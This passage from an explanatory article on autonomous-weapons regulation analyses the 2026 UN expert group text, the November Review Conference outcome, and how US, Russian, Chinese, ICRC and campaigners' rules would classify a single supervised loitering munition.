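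The group had more trouble with the three verbs, dropping "identify" in May 2025 and restoring it that December, as Sari recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Because "and" joins the verbs, a weapon might fall outside the text if a human contributes to any one of them. Suppose an operator glances at each vehicle in the valley and confirms the label "launcher", and the munitions then choose which launchers to attack and when. A government could claim that a person had identified the targets. Sari accepts this claim if the operator has actually established what a particular vehicle is, because that operator has in practice selected it. To deal with merely nominal confirmation, he recommended dropping "identify" and treating it as part of "select", but the group kept all three verbs.

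A weapon can still fit the UN text's description when people set the criteria. Under the chair's explanation, it fits if they have chosen only a category, such as missile launchers, and the machine finds the individual launchers, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves picked out a specific group, such as a particular formation of vehicles. The UN text would therefore not cover the CBU-105, for the same reason that the United States calls it semi-autonomous.

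The opening words may prove the broadest. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The chair maintained that "operating together" meant the same, but Sari doubts it. In a network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a distant computer may classify it and the nearest launcher may fire, with a different combination for the next target. Equipment that is not a weapon might then need a legal review because it could contribute to an attack. Even so, SIPRI concluded that the chair's earlier draft did not cover decision support systems. Lavender or Maven would not be covered as long as a person selects each target, however briefly.

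Negotiators cut much else from the text in the last days. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on cuts. The final text keeps the principle that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, but it no longer mentions ethics, design and development, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Sari had relied on those last four qualities in August, when he argued that an army should delegate part of the checking to a machine only if the operator can anticipate how the machine will do it and account for it later. The chair pointed to a remaining requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects, which covers some of what was cut, in less detail.

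### What the November conference decided

The experts could only make recommendations. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement among the member states to spend two more years on an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group will develop the instrument and recommend its legal status, possibly as a binding protocol.

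This was less than a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites the conference president as saying that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the states settled on "develop". By September, 76 states had backed negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 members, according to Human Rights Watch. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states support a binding treaty and names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Under the consensus rule, any one of these opponents could have blocked a treaty.

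Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. After more than a decade of discussion, the states have agreed to produce something, but a weapon that falls under paragraph 25 is no more restricted than it was before September. The existing laws of war apply to it, as they do to every weapon.

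### What human role each side asks for

The United States prefers the term "judgment" to "control". In March 2026 its delegation rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". It argues that existing law already requires people to judge whether a target is lawful and whether civilian harm would be excessive, and that the right amount of human input depends on the weapon. A defence against drones may need less real-time human input than a munition loitering over a city. In an earlier submission, cited in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), the United States said that a computer might perform some functions better than a person.

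Russia uses the word "control", but this commits it to little. Its delegate told the September meeting that human control is an important means of complying with the law, that each state should choose the form it takes, and that there are no convincing arguments for new restrictions. Russia and the United States both oppose binding rules, but the United States disputes human control as a standard, while Russia accepts it and wants to decide for itself what it requires.

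The United Kingdom's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set beforehand, so the policy could permit weapons with a human on the loop or out of it. At the September meeting, British diplomats spoke only about the process and asked for a mandate with broad support.

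China also spoke only about process in September, but a working paper it submitted to the group in 2022 was more specific. It described an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, has no human intervention or control throughout its task, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon that a human can veto fails at least two of these conditions. A weapon must meet all five to count as unacceptable, and hardly any existing weapon would, so China could support a ban on such weapons with little effect on its own forces.

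The ICRC is less concerned with whether the supervisor is in or on the loop than with what the weapon attacks and whether its user can foresee the result. ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that are designed or used to target humans directly, and limiting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. These limits follow from its view that people must make the legal judgments when they activate a weapon.

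Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous systems, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The coalition also wants a future treaty to leave out the word "lethal", because killing is an effect of a weapon's use and not a characteristic of the weapon. This is a sound objection to paragraph 25, since the same munition may destroy an empty launcher or one with a crew. The chair's capability reading reduces the problem, but a state that rejected it could say that its weapons only attack equipment.

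States agreed on the wording despite some of these differences. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase. Austria supported the same report, although it wanted humans always to remain in control and thought the outcome fell well below its expectations.

### One munition under five rules

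Take the munitions in the first valley again. They attack missile launchers unless a supervisor vetoes the attack, and the radio link works.

| Rule or proposal | Does it cover the munition? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Yes, as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Two senior reviews, because it hunts targets instead of defending a base, ship or vehicle |
| UN text of September 2026 | Yes, on the chair's reading | The text calls for human judgment and control but binds nobody |
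| China's "unacceptable" category | No, because the supervisor can stop it | No ban |
| ICRC proposal | Yes | Allowed against launchers within limits, but banned if its effects are unpredictable |
| Stop Killer Robots proposal | Yes | Banned if people can't meaningfully control it, otherwise restricted |

The munition and its supervisor are the same in every row. Small changes to the munition or its orders move it between categories. If the brigade adds enemy soldiers to the target list, the ICRC and the campaigners would ban it outright, while the American directive would still require only its two reviews. If engineers remove the veto mode so that every attack needs approval, the munition becomes semi-autonomous in American terms and falls outside the UN text. If they only put that mode behind a password, the munition can still attack without intervention, so a rule based on capability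 ought to cover it.

The brigade could also change how it describes the target. If a drone films twelve launchers parked together and the commander orders an attack on that formation, a person has chosen a specific group. The directive's senior reviews and the UN description then no longer apply, even if the munitions divide the launchers among themselves. On the chair's reading, calling everything in the valley one "group" would not have the same effect, because the commander would have picked an area and a type of target and left the munitions to find the vehicles.
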